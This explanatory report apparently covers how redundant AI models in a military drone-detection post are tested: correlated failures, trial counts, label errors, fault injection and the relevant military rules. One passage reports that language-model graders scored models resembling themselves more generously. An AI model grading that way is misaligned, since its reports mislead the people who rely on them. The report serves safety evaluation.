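Testing every pair of models from a long list of candidates takes a lot of labelled data. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked in the models' ordinary writing for a warning sign that would require less of it. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 language models, then used a compression program to measure how much each pair's texts had in common.

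A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two similar texts take up less space when compressed together. If C is the compressed size,

distance = (C of both together − smaller C) ÷ larger C.

Two answers that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. Some of this distance only reflects which characters each model uses. Tieman and Markou therefore repeated the calculation with each answer's bytes shuffled, and kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled texts didn't explain.

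The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each of the 703 pairs of models, the researchers measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, and corrected this for chance. They estimated the chance level for each pair from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers matched.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more made fewer identical errors. After allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the rank correlation between distance in writing and identical errors was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four. Corrected agreement fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar. Similarity in meaning, the more obvious measure, showed almost no trend.

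The result is fragile. Without the scrambling step, models with more distant texts shared slightly more errors, not fewer. Before the adjustment for meaning, the estimate ranged from about −0.03 to −0.15, depending on the method used to allow for accuracy. Tieman and Markou give reasons for their choices, but even a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in the pairs' rankings. They also tested only pairs of models, not voting.

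A buyer could use the method to decide which language models to test together first. It can't replace testing them together. It also wouldn't work on an image classifier that outputs a single label, because there is no text to compress.

### How much of the promised gain a vote delivers

Redundancy effectiveness is the share of the gain expected under independence that voting actually delivers:

redundancy effectiveness = (one model's failure rate − the vote's failure rate) ÷ (one model's failure rate − the vote's failure rate under independence).

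In the earlier example with shared hard objects, a 2-out-of-3 vote cut the failure rate from 5% to 3.69%. If the models had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to 0.725%. The vote's effectiveness is the actual reduction divided by the reduction expected under independence, or 1.31 ÷ 4.275, which is about 31%. The score is negative when a vote does worse than its average member. It can also exceed 100%, as it did when each model had its own hard objects. The vote then failed on only 0.27% of objects, for a score of about 111%.

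The measure comes from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests, as a buyer would reject an obviously bad product, and ran the rest on about 10 ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases per problem, such as the largest input allowed.

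For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, one shared failure is expected by chance (6 × 5 ÷ 30). On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, compared with 72% on edge cases. The researchers conclude that failures are more strongly correlated on difficult inputs. This is plausible, but the significance score they used rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, which may explain some of the increase.

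| Programs in each group | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| All in one programming language | 37% | 37% |
| In different programming languages | 44% | 44% |

Changing the prompt made little difference. The choice of models mattered most. The best pair (GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reached 59% in groups of three and 69% in groups of five. The overall gain was still small. An average program completely solved 88% of the problems, compared with 90% for a group of three and 91% for a group of five.

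High effectiveness doesn't mean that a system is reliable. Groups of five programs from one model had much lower effectiveness than mixed groups, but they solved 94% of the problems, compared with 91% for mixed groups. The researchers explain that strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they made up more of the single-model groups. The strongest mixed pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97% of the problems, but GPT-OSS alone solved 98%, so a buyer who chose by effectiveness would have missed the best option.

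The measure also hides large shortfalls when failures are rare. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million to 37, but the rate would have been about one per million if failures were independent. Voting was therefore 95% effective, yet it failed about 37 times as often as it would have with independent failures. Reports on safety-critical systems should give the vote's failure rate first, with the effectiveness beside it.

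Nogueira and colleagues' figures aren't comparable with the 31% in the airfield example. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for a problem, whereas the airfield example counts each object separately. They also left out the largest frontier models and used contest problems, which are very different from military work, so their 43% doesn't apply to military systems, although a military test can use their formula.

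The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault of relying on overall totals where the layout of a grid mattered. Two models can therefore look different on a short test and still share a weakness that a longer test would expose.

### How many trials are enough?

A test on 1,000 images gives only a rough estimate of the joint failure rate. If both models fail on 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. For a safety claim, testers usually want an upper limit on the rate, which is simplest to calculate when the test finds no joint failures.

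If the true joint failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

A test of 1,000 images with no joint failures shows only that the joint failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images with no joint failures. At one image a minute, that would take about three weeks of testing around the clock.

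The test must also produce no joint failures. If one occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if two occur, it rises to about 6.3/n. Allowing for one failure therefore requires about 47,000 trials, and allowing for two requires about 63,000. Testers should fix the number of trials in advance, because the bound is too optimistic if they keep testing until the result looks good.

The 3/n rule requires the trials to be independent of each other, which is different from requiring the models to fail independently. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, but a gull that stays in view for 20 seconds appears in 600 nearly identical frames. A model that mistakes the gull for a drone in one frame will probably do so in most of the others, so the 600 frames are closer to one trial than to 600. The trials must also be representative of the conditions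 the system will face, so 30,000 different gulls filmed on a clear morning would not be enough.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that testers also measure shared failures again after every update. An armed force that changes models every few months could have to run 30,000 new trials each time.

### Why two good results can't be multiplied

Multiplying two models' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. A supplier that assumes independence might run 300 trials, see neither model fail, and conclude by the 3/n rule that each fails on less than 1% of inputs. Multiplying 1% by 1% would then put the rate of joint failure below 1 in 10,000, with a hundredth of the trials that a direct test would need.

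But the 300 trials can't show that the failures are independent, which the multiplication assumes. If both models fail on the same 1% of inputs, there is still about a 5% chance that neither fails in the test. The test shows only that joint failures occur on less than about 1% of inputs.

The error grows as the models improve. In the table, the correlation stays at 0.37, as in the 1,000-image example, while both models' failure rates fall.

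| Each model wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong at a correlation of 0.37 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 2% | 8 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.37% | 37 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.037% | about 370 |

When failures are rare, a supplier's test that finds no sign of correlation is weak evidence that the models fail independently. Suppose two models each fail on 10 of 1,000 images. If they fail independently, the expected number of joint failures is 0.1, so the test will probably find none. If joint failures were ten times as common, the test would still find none about 37% of the time. Ruling out that tenfold excess takes about 3,000 trials without a joint failure. Such a test limits the joint failure rate directly, so there is no need to multiply the models' individual failure rates.

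### Rare conditions and hard test sets

A low overall joint failure rate can hide a complete failure in one condition. Suppose a new type of drone makes up 1 in 10,000 of the objects near the airfield, and every model misses it every time. If the models never fail together on anything else, their joint failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In a random test of 30,000 objects, the drone would appear three times on average, and would have a 5% chance of not appearing at all.

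Testers can deal with this by setting a separate target for each important condition. If 1% of objects appear in fog, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 300 of them. If the models never fail together on those 300, the test shows only that the joint failure rate in fog is below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers need 3,000 objects in fog, which they have to collect deliberately.

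They can then calculate an overall rate by weighting the rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs. If the models fail together on 0.01% of objects in clear air and 2% in fog, and 1% of objects appear in fog, the overall rate is about 0.03%. At a foggier airfield, where 10% of objects appear in fog, it is about 0.21%. Keeping the rates separate lets the army recalculate when it moves the system, without repeating the whole test.

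Separate tables can also help explain why models fail together. In the earlier example with shared hard objects, the correlation between two models' failures is 0.30 across all objects but zero within both the easy and the hard groups. The overall correlation comes entirely from combining the two groups, so adding training data for unfamiliar shapes at dusk would probably help more than adding a model from another supplier.

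Researchers often collect images that models have already got wrong, rather than images from hard conditions, because strong models make too few errors on ordinary images to compare. For the same reason, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) advises aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%, with at least 1,000 trials per classifier. This is sensible for comparing how models behave, but a safety-critical model should be right much more often, and its error rate on harder images doesn't show how often it will fail in service.

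Choosing images by the models' own failures can even reverse the result. Suppose the testers keep only the 80 images that at least one of the two airfield models got wrong. Each model fails on 50 of the 80, or 62.5%, so independence predicts that both will fail on 39%. They fail together on only 20, or 25%, which gives a correlation of −0.6. The models therefore look well suited to back each other up, even though they failed together eight times as often as independence predicts on the full set of images. A collection like this is useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often models fail together.

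### When the answer key is wrong

Wrong labels are also concentrated among shared failures. If someone has labelled a picture of a gull "drone", every model that correctly identifies the gull will appear to make the same mistake.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found 1,892 images that all of them appeared to get wrong. Other researchers had checked the ImageNet labels by hand and found 11.1% of them wrong. Among the 1,892 images, 61% of those with a clear verdict from the hand check had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that every classifier misidentified.

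Deliberately hard test sets can also contain many wrong labels. Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard, which was built from images that one model couldn't classify, had no correct label. In ImageNet-A, another hard set, about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ordinary ImageNet. The rate may be lower because its makers asked people to select clear pictures from those the models had failed on.

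Suppose a recheck of the airfield images shows that 12 of the 20 shared failures were wrong labels, and that these are the 12 on which the models gave identical answers. Both models were right on those images. Each model then has 38 errors instead of 50, they share 8 instead of 20, and the correlation falls from 0.37 to 0.18. The identical error rate falls from 1.2% to zero.

The same screening can help testers find bad labels. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, all the usable answers to 134 of 1,500 questions matched each other and contradicted the label. Either the models made the same error or the label is wrong, and only a person who rechecks the question can tell which. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged suspect questions using a statistical model of how different AI models answer. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or debatable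 label, compared with 3% of the others.

Testers should recheck the labels for a random sample of the apparent successes as well as for the shared failures. Rechecking only the failures would remove the wrong labels that count against the models but keep any that count in their favour, such as when the answer key and the models both label a drone as a bird.

A language model also should not do the checking alone, because Kim and colleagues' graders accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to judge written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

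### Why low disagreement proves little

Once the system is in service, nobody labels every object, so the crew may have only the disagreements between models as evidence of errors. If two models disagree on 6% of objects, at least one is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 3%. The disagreement rate can't give an upper limit, because when both models give an object the same wrong label, their agreement looks the same as when both are right.

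Suppose the two models' disagreements fall from 60 per 1,000 objects to 20 after both suppliers retrain on the airfield's recordings. The models may have improved, so that each is now wrong on 10 objects and they never fail on the same one. Or each may still be wrong on 50 objects, with both now giving the same wrong label on 40 of them. Each model's error rate is 1% in the first case and 5% in the second, but the operator sees 20 disagreements per 1,000 objects in both.

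To distinguish the two, testers have to take a random sample of objects on which the models agreed and find out what each object really was, for example from flight records or a recovered drone. The 3/n rule applies here too. If they check 3,000 such objects and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the agreed labels are wrong.

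## How is the complete system tested?

Counting shared failures shows how often two models are wrong together, but testers also need to know whether the airfield's alarm sounds in time, what happens when equipment breaks, and how the operator responds. They start with single models, which are cheap to test repeatedly, and finish with real drones and operators.

Suppose the post has two image models from different suppliers, both processing video from one camera, and a voter that compares their labels. As in the earlier scheme, a detection by either model sounds the alarm, but the operator receives a request to fire only if both detect a drone. The designers have specified two fallbacks. If one model fails, the system continues with the other but sends no requests to fire. If the camera fails, the screen shows a warning and the crew watch the approach themselves.

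The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives official American advice on such tests to government teams that test systems during development. It mainly covers machine learning and leaves most questions about generative AI to later editions.

### Hazards and shared components

Testers first write down what the system must not do. This post must not miss a drone, request fire on a crewed aircraft, sound the alarm too late, or give so many false alarms that the crew ignore it. Testers also need to set a limit for each hazard before testing starts. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-weapon detector whose maker is rewarded only for detecting attacks. Training would then increase false alarms, perhaps until the detector became unusable.

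Next, testers list everything that both models depend on, because one fault there can defeat both.

| Shared component | What one fault could do |
|---|---|
| Camera | Both models receive the same dirty or frozen picture |
| Video link | Both lose frames or receive damaged ones |
| Computer | Overheating slows both models, and a crash stops both |
| Clock | The voter compares labels from different moments |
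| Definition of "drone" | Both models learn the same wrong category |
| Voter | Two right labels produce a wrong result, or none |
| Operator's screen | The crew don't see a correct alarm |

The list should include people and procedures too. In an analysis summarised by the Department of Defense, Cummings examined two accidents with self-driving cars. One car dragged a pedestrian and the other hit a bus. Cummings found weaknesses in oversight, design, maintenance and testing, including road maps with the wrong number of lanes. Each layer might have stopped an accident, but their weaknesses coincided. At the airfield, an out-of-date list of friendly flights could contribute to an accident as the maps did.

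### Each model alone

The Department of Defense advises testers to finish testing an AI component by itself before connecting it to anything, and then to connect components gradually. Otherwise it is hard to tell which component caused a failure.

It also calls for separate measurements of average and worst-case performance. Testers ordinarily sample some conditions and assume that results change smoothly between them. This works for most of an aircraft's behaviour, but a detector might find a drone at 500 and 600 metres and miss it at 550. Testers therefore search for failures as well. They might start with a picture that the model only just gets right, change the light or background slightly, keep any change that lowers the model's score, and repeat until the model fails. This search shows that a failure exists but doesn't measure how common it is.

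Metamorphic testing lets testers use recordings that nobody has labelled. For example, a drone in a mirror-image picture is still a drone, so if the model's label changes when testers flip the picture, at least one of the two labels is wrong. However, a model that makes the same mistake on both pictures will pass.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that government testers can't always query a model separately from the product that contains it. At the airfield, testers wouldn't be able to count how often both models were wrong if they saw only the result of the vote. The contract should therefore entitle them to each model's labels, response times and version number.

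### Removing the second model

Testers then run both models on the same recordings and count the joint failures, as described in the previous section. Recordings are better than repeated flights because no two flights look exactly alike, and a small difference can change a label. Testers can also run the search for failures on both models at once, keeping only the changes that lower both scores. This finds weaknesses that an enemy could use against the whole system.

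Testers measure what the second model contributes by removing it and running the same recordings again. The Department of Defense lists comparison with another model among its test methods, though not as a way to measure redundancy. The table gives invented results for 200 drones and 800 other objects.

| System | Drones with no alarm | False alarms | Drones with no request to fire | Wrong requests to fire |
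|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 10 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Second model alone | 14 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| First model and an exact copy | 10 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Both models | 6 | 31 | 18 | 5 |

Compared with the first model alone, the pair misses four fewer drones and makes 11 fewer wrong requests to fire. But it gives 15 more false alarms and withholds the request to fire on eight more real drones. Pairing the first model with an exact copy of itself changes nothing, so the effect comes from the differences between the models, not from the voter.

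The comparison is fair only if the single model is tuned as well as possible. Suppose testers lower the first model's detection threshold and find that it, too, misses six drones and gives 31 false alarms. The second model would then not improve the alarm, although it would still prevent wrong requests to fire. Testers should choose the threshold on one set of recordings and make the comparison on another.

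### Injecting faults

Equipment faults are rare in ordinary trials, so testers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. They can put a small program between two components, such as the camera and the models, to alter the data that pass through it. They run a scenario without a fault, repeat it with a fault that starts at a known moment, and compare the logs.

For each fault, testers record how long the system takes to detect it, how many wrong results the voter accepts, and how long the system takes to reach its safe fallback state. They also check that the operator sees the right warning and that the system recovers when the fault ends.

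In the invented scenario below, a drone appears two kilometres away as the fault begins and arrives 40 seconds later. The models produce ten results a second, so an undetected fault that makes every result wrong produces 400 wrong results before the drone arrives.

| Fault | Detected after | Wrong results accepted | Fallback reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera repeats one frame of empty sky | 2 s | 30 | 3 s |
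| Second model replies 3 seconds late | 1 s | 0 | 1 s |
| First model labels the drone a bird | 0.1 s | 0 | Not needed |
| Both models label it a bird | Never | 400 | Never |
| Video link loses a fifth of its data | 15 s | 90 | 16 s |
| Second model late, first model wrong | 1 s (delay only) | 390 | 1 s |

**A frozen camera** sends both models the same picture of empty sky, so they agree perfectly, and a voter that checks only for agreement would never detect the fault. A separate check in the example system compares successive frames, since even pictures of clear sky contain faint noise that changes from one frame to the next. Testers should also try putting new timestamps on the old picture, which would get past a check that reads only the time.

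**When one model replies late**, the voter in the example waits one second and then continues without it. This does no harm because the first model's detection has already sounded the alarm. A shorter delay can be worse because the voter never treats the model as late. If every reply takes 0.9 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 45 metres before each request to fire. An intermittent delay might make the voter drop and restore the model repeatedly. Testers also need to check that the voter discards old replies, because a label from three seconds ago may describe a different object.

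Testers **simulate a confident wrong answer** by replacing the first model's label with "bird, 99%". The second model still reports a drone, so the alarm sounds and the operator sees the conflict. If testers replace both labels, nothing in this system detects the error. The voter has applied its rule correctly, and the only protection is that identical errors are rare. A separate rule on speed or size might catch some of these errors, and this test would show whether it does. Fault injection can't measure how often both models make the same error in service, so testers also need the joint failure count.

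Testers should simulate **a degraded video link** gradually, for example by raising the data loss from 1% to 50%, and note the level at which labels become unreliable and the level at which the system gives a warning. If labels become unreliable at 10% loss but the warning appears only at 30%, the system produces unreliable labels without a warning between those levels. Both models may make the same mistakes in that range because they receive the same damaged pictures.

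**Two faults at once** can defeat a system that handles each of them separately. In the last row, the voter drops the late model as designed. The remaining model then labels the drone a bird, with no second label to contradict it. The system reaches its supposed safe state after one second but accepts wrong results until the drone arrives. Twelve single faults make 66 possible pairs, before any variation in timing. Testers can start with pairs in which the first fault disables the check that would catch the second.

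### The voter and the switch

The voter can be a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone stops the system from working. It is much easier to test than an image model, which can't be tested on every possible picture of a drone. If two models can each return "drone", "bird", "aircraft", "nothing", no reply or an unreadable reply, the voter can receive 36 combinations, and testers can try them all.

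Testers should also stop the voter, restart it while a drone is approaching, and overload it with a flock of 50 gulls. If the voter stops, the screen may show no alert. A separate timer that sounds a warning when the voter's updates stop would reveal the failure, and testers should break the timer too.

The Department of Defense's most detailed advice on combined models is about runtime assurance with a more dependable model as the backup. Testers have to verify that the monitor detects in real time when the main model is unreliable, and that the system switches promptly to the backup and back. They must also check that the parts don't interact harmfully and that the whole system works within the available power and cooling. If the backup is a person, testers have to look for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

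The department also requires the backup to perform well in the cases where the system uses it. Objects that are hard for the main model are often hard for the backup too, so a backup that is accurate on average can still fail in those cases.

Adding a monitor therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of testing AI. The Department of Defense describes a choice between a single model that is hard to test and a multi-part system that is also hard to test. Testers should count needless switches as well as missed ones, because each needless switch replaces the better model for no benefit.

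### Simulated missions and real hardware

Up to this point, testers have mostly used recordings and short scenarios. A simulated mission can last a whole night, with weather, friendly flights and several drones arriving together. It can also include situations too dangerous to stage, such as a crewed helicopter crossing the path of a drone attack.

According to the Department of Defense, integration will probably begin in a purely digital simulation. Testers then add real hardware to the simulation (hardware-in-the-loop), before moving to a prototype and finally to equipment close to the production version. Each stage is more realistic than the last but takes longer to prepare. If testers discover a fault in a model late, the developers may have to return to collecting data and training.

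A simulator that works well for conventional equipment may give misleading results for a system that contains AI models, because the models can react to details in an image that people and older software ignore. The Department of Defense therefore wants the simulator validated again before testers use it for AI. It also warns that small errors in simulated timing can change how the system behaves. The department judged that simulation was not yet ready in 2025 for testing AI under realistic mission conditions.

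These weaknesses can make a second model seem more or less useful than it is. If the simulator draws unnatural edges around drones, both models may fail on images that would cause no problem in real flights. If it leaves out the low sun that dazzles the real camera, testers will miss a failure that both models share. Testers can check for these errors by reproducing some real flights in the simulator and comparing which objects both models miss in the real and simulated versions.

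Real hardware can have faults that simulations tend to omit. For example, two models running on one computer in a closed cabinet may be fast enough in a laboratory but too slow in hot weather. The Department of Defense argues that testing anything other than the actual software on its intended processors risks missing important failures. The faults in the table are therefore worth injecting again at this stage by physical means, such as unplugging a cable or covering the lens.

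### Live trials with operators

In a live trial, testers fly a mix of drones, balloons, model aircraft and friendly helicopters at the post without telling the crew when the drones will come. The fire button sends a signal to a recorder instead of a weapon. Some crews use both models and others use only the better one, and they swap systems halfway through so that one good crew doesn't decide the result. Testers compare how many drones reach the fuel store, how often crews approve firing at something that isn't a drone, and how long each decision takes.

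Trials with operators repeat the comparison with one model removed, because operators' reactions may cancel out a gain that the models showed on recordings. Operators who see two matching labels might approve requests faster but check them less. To find out, testers can make both models label a helicopter as a drone and see whether the crew notice. Published experiments on agreement among several AI advisers used civilians, so testing military crews would also fill a gap in research.

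The Department of Defense passes on advice from its AI office to assess training with representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. The office also recommends measuring workload in normal and unusually demanding conditions, and comparing operators' trust in the system with its actual performance. The department adds that tests of people who monitor an AI system should cover boredom. An operator who has seen no threats for six hours may respond differently from one at the start of a shift.

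The Department of Defense wants testers to establish whether decisions had valid reasons, because a good outcome reached by luck is little evidence of how the next mission will go. For example, a crew might hold fire on a helicopter because they recognised it, or because their radio had failed and nobody could give permission. For the airfield, checking the reasons means keeping each model's labels, the screen recording and the operator's explanation together.

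Some trials should have no script, so that crews and the people flying the drones can try things the designers didn't expect. The AI office recommends this kind of free play for finding emergent behaviour, which appears only when components or people interact. It concedes that there is no ready-made way to measure such behaviour.

### Monitoring after delivery

Testing continues after the system enters service because its surroundings change. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), states that AI models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data. It recommends equipment that records what a model did and the data that led to it, so that developers can retrain the model.

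Some makers of self-driving cars save recordings when the AI system and the driver disagree, so people have less data to sort. The airfield could do the same when its two models disagree, or when the operator rejects a label that both gave. It would still need the random checks of agreed labels described earlier.

Changes in the input can give an earlier warning. After the first snowfall, software could detect that the camera's pictures no longer resemble the training images. The Department of Defense describes this method and advises crews and testers to agree in advance on a level of performance that triggers action. If the models come from two suppliers, the software has to compare the pictures with each model's training data separately, because the second model is a weak check on the first if snow is unfamiliar to both.

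Much of this monitoring assumes a fast connection to a data centre. The National Academies point out that forward bases often won't have one, especially in a crisis, and may have to retrain and retest models locally. Two bases could then have models with the same names but different errors. A test result from one base would apply to the other only if both had the same versions.

### When one supplier's model changes

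The joint failure rate applies only to the pair of models tested, so replacing either model makes the old figure invalid. In the previous section's test of 1,000 images, each model was wrong on 50 and both were wrong on 20. Suppose the second model is replaced with one that is wrong on only 30 images, but the first model is also wrong on all 30. The new model is more accurate than the old one, but joint failures have risen from 20 to 30.

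Retraining a model has the same effect, even if the supplier and product name stay the same. The Department of Defense warns that testers generally can't predict how much a model's performance will change after retraining. But some of the earlier evidence about the complete system still applies.

| Earlier evidence | After a change to the second model |
|---|---|
| First model's own results | Still valid |
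| Joint failures and the gain over one model | No longer valid |
| Voter's 36 combinations | Valid if the labels and message format are the same |
| Detection of a frozen camera | Probably valid, but worth one repeat |
| Late or wrong replies from the second model | Needs repeating |
| Trials with operators | Need repeating if the pattern of disagreement changes |

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. At the airfield, testers would first run the new model alone, then run the new pair on the stored recordings. They would look closely at objects that the old pair handled correctly and the new pair gets wrong. The National Academies call for testing a retrained model on both earlier and newly observed conditions, so the test set should include recent recordings that neither supplier has used for training. The Department of Defense says that regression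 tests for systems that keep learning have to cover worst-case as well as average performance.

The testers would then repeat the comparison with one model removed, along with every injected fault that involves the new model. Next, the new model could run at the post for several weeks without affecting the alarm, while testers compare its labels with those of the old pair. If the new pair disagreed noticeably more or less often than the old pair, the testers would run a short trial with operators. A safety claim for the new pair needs as many trials as one for the first pair.

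Testing a new model alongside an existing one takes much less work if testers have kept the recordings and the existing model's labels, because they only need to run the new model to count joint failures. If they have kept only accuracy percentages, they have to run both. Changing one model at a time lets testers tell which change caused a new failure.

Sometimes the old model becomes unavailable before the new one is ready, for example because its supplier cancels the contract. It is then safer to use the already tested single-model fallback until the new pair passes its tests. The crew go without requests to fire during that time, but they don't depend on an untested combination.

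### Gaps in the guidance and the evidence

The Department of Defense tells testers to look for unexpected interactions when they connect components, and warns that a weakness in one can lead to cascading failures. The main chapters of its guidebook don't explain how to test a vote between AI models, inject faults or measure shared failures. The department also lists less redundancy among the benefits of integrating separate systems. It probably means less wasteful duplication, but a manager trying to save money could remove a backup that the system needs.

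The Department of Defense also suggests that several AI components may need to be trained together to be compatible. This may help when one model uses another's output, but it would give the two image models the same training data, which could reduce their diversity.

When the department published the guidebook in February 2025, it acknowledged that it had no official guidance on how to meet its own requirement to verify and validate training data. It also acknowledged that the armed services had not published procedures for verifying and validating machine-learning models, and that measures of how well people and machines work as a team were incomplete.

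The National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had no "standard and repeatable process" for testing, acquiring and maintaining AI. They knew of no commercial product that met the Air Force's need to train and maintain models across scattered bases. They also told the Air Force to test for cascading effects between AI systems, which it would have had to do without a settled process for testing even one system.

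How armed forces divide up testing adds to the problem. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers work in separate organisations with different aims, which makes their results hard to combine. It also says that American military testers often struggle to assess how systems exchange data. Two suppliers could therefore each submit excellent test results even if nobody had run their models on the same picture.

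No armed force appears to have published a trial that ran the same missions with and without a second AI model and measured the difference. The F-16's ground-collision system and the two networks that read runway signs, both described earlier, don't provide this evidence. Classified trials may exist, but without a published one, outsiders can't check claims that a second model has made a particular military system safer.

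## Which rules require these tests, and are they followed?

An American supplier of the airfield's drone-detection post would have to satisfy several sets of military rules. These require a good deal of testing, but none requires counting how often two AI models are wrong on the same input. Civil aviation rules are stricter, because a manufacturer must justify its claim that components are independent before it can use redundancy to reduce the work required on each one.

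| Rule | Whom it binds | Redundancy, independence and interacting models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US defence organisations that develop or use weapons with autonomous functions | No test of whether redundant models fail together |
| MIL-STD-882E | US programmes and contractors, through their contracts | Credit for "redundant, independent" safeguards; optional analysis of common causes and interactions |
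| Section 1533 | The US Department of Defense | No mention of any of them |
| Defence Standard 00-056 | British defence contractors, through their contracts | Contractor must support any claim of independence; no set method |
| NATO's AI principles | Member states, as a political commitment | No specific requirement |
| Civil aviation rules | Manufacturers seeking certification | Independence must be justified before redundancy earns credit |

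The Pentagon's testing guidebook is not in the table because it is advice, and a programme can ignore it.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons

The department reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. It mainly requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that this doesn't require manual control. A person can judge the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

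Developers must verify the weapon's hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. After a change to the software, they must run regression tests to check that the weapon's safety features still work. These tests could expose a shared failure only if they happen to include an input that both models get wrong. A developer can meet the requirement by testing the complete weapon without recording each model's answers.

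Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Under section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the department must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, but it doesn't have to include test results.

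The airfield post would probably not need this approval, because its operator authorises every shot. It would be exempt even if it fired by itself under supervision, provided it fired only at equipment, not people, and was defending a crewed base against a sudden or massed attack. The testing requirements would still apply to the post, but not to a language model that summarises intelligence for a planner, because the model isn't part of a weapon, even though its summary may influence what the planner decides to strike.

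### MIL-STD-882E on system safety

MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012, is the American military's standard method for managing safety risks. Engineers list the hazards, rate how severe and how likely each one is, reduce the risks, and get an official of suitable rank to accept what remains. Engineers can't estimate a failure rate for software from wear or breakage, so the standard instead considers how much control the software has. The more control it has, and the worse the possible accident, the more analysis the developer must do.

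| Software's role where an accident could kill | Analysis required, besides in-depth safety testing |
|---|---|
| Nothing else can intervene in time | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| An independent safeguard or an operator has time to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Several redundant, independent safeguards cover the hazard | Requirements, architecture and design |
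| It informs an operator, who need not act to prevent the accident | Requirements and architecture |

Redundancy can therefore reduce the safety work the standard requires. If the airfield's supplier persuades the programme office that its two image models are independent safeguards, it no longer has to analyse the code. This skips little useful safety work, because a neural network's errors come mostly from its training. But the exemption depends on the office accepting that the models are independent, and the standard gives no number or test for independence.

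The rule requires redundant safeguards to cover each hazardous condition. On a strict reading, two models that share one camera do not count as redundant in fog, even if each compensates well for the other's errors on a clear day.

The standard also contains optional tasks, which the supplier has to do only if contracting officials add them to the contract. One covers common-cause failures and harmful interactions between parts of a system, and another covers hazards that arise when separate systems work together. A buyer who wants a joint failure count could add these tasks and specify the count in the contract, without waiting for a new rule.

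### Section 1533 on assessing AI models

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the law Congress passed in December 2025 to standardize how the Defense Department assesses its AI. A team led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must write the assessment framework by 1 June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and documentation of how developers built each model.

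Congress did not mention redundancy, independence or interacting models, so the department could comply by assessing each model separately. It may also accept assessments by other government agencies. This would save work, but those assessments wouldn't show how often two models fail together unless an agency had run both on the same inputs.

The team can add anything else it considers appropriate, so it could still require joint testing. If the documentation names each model's training data and base model, a buyer could also find out whether two suppliers had started from the same base model.

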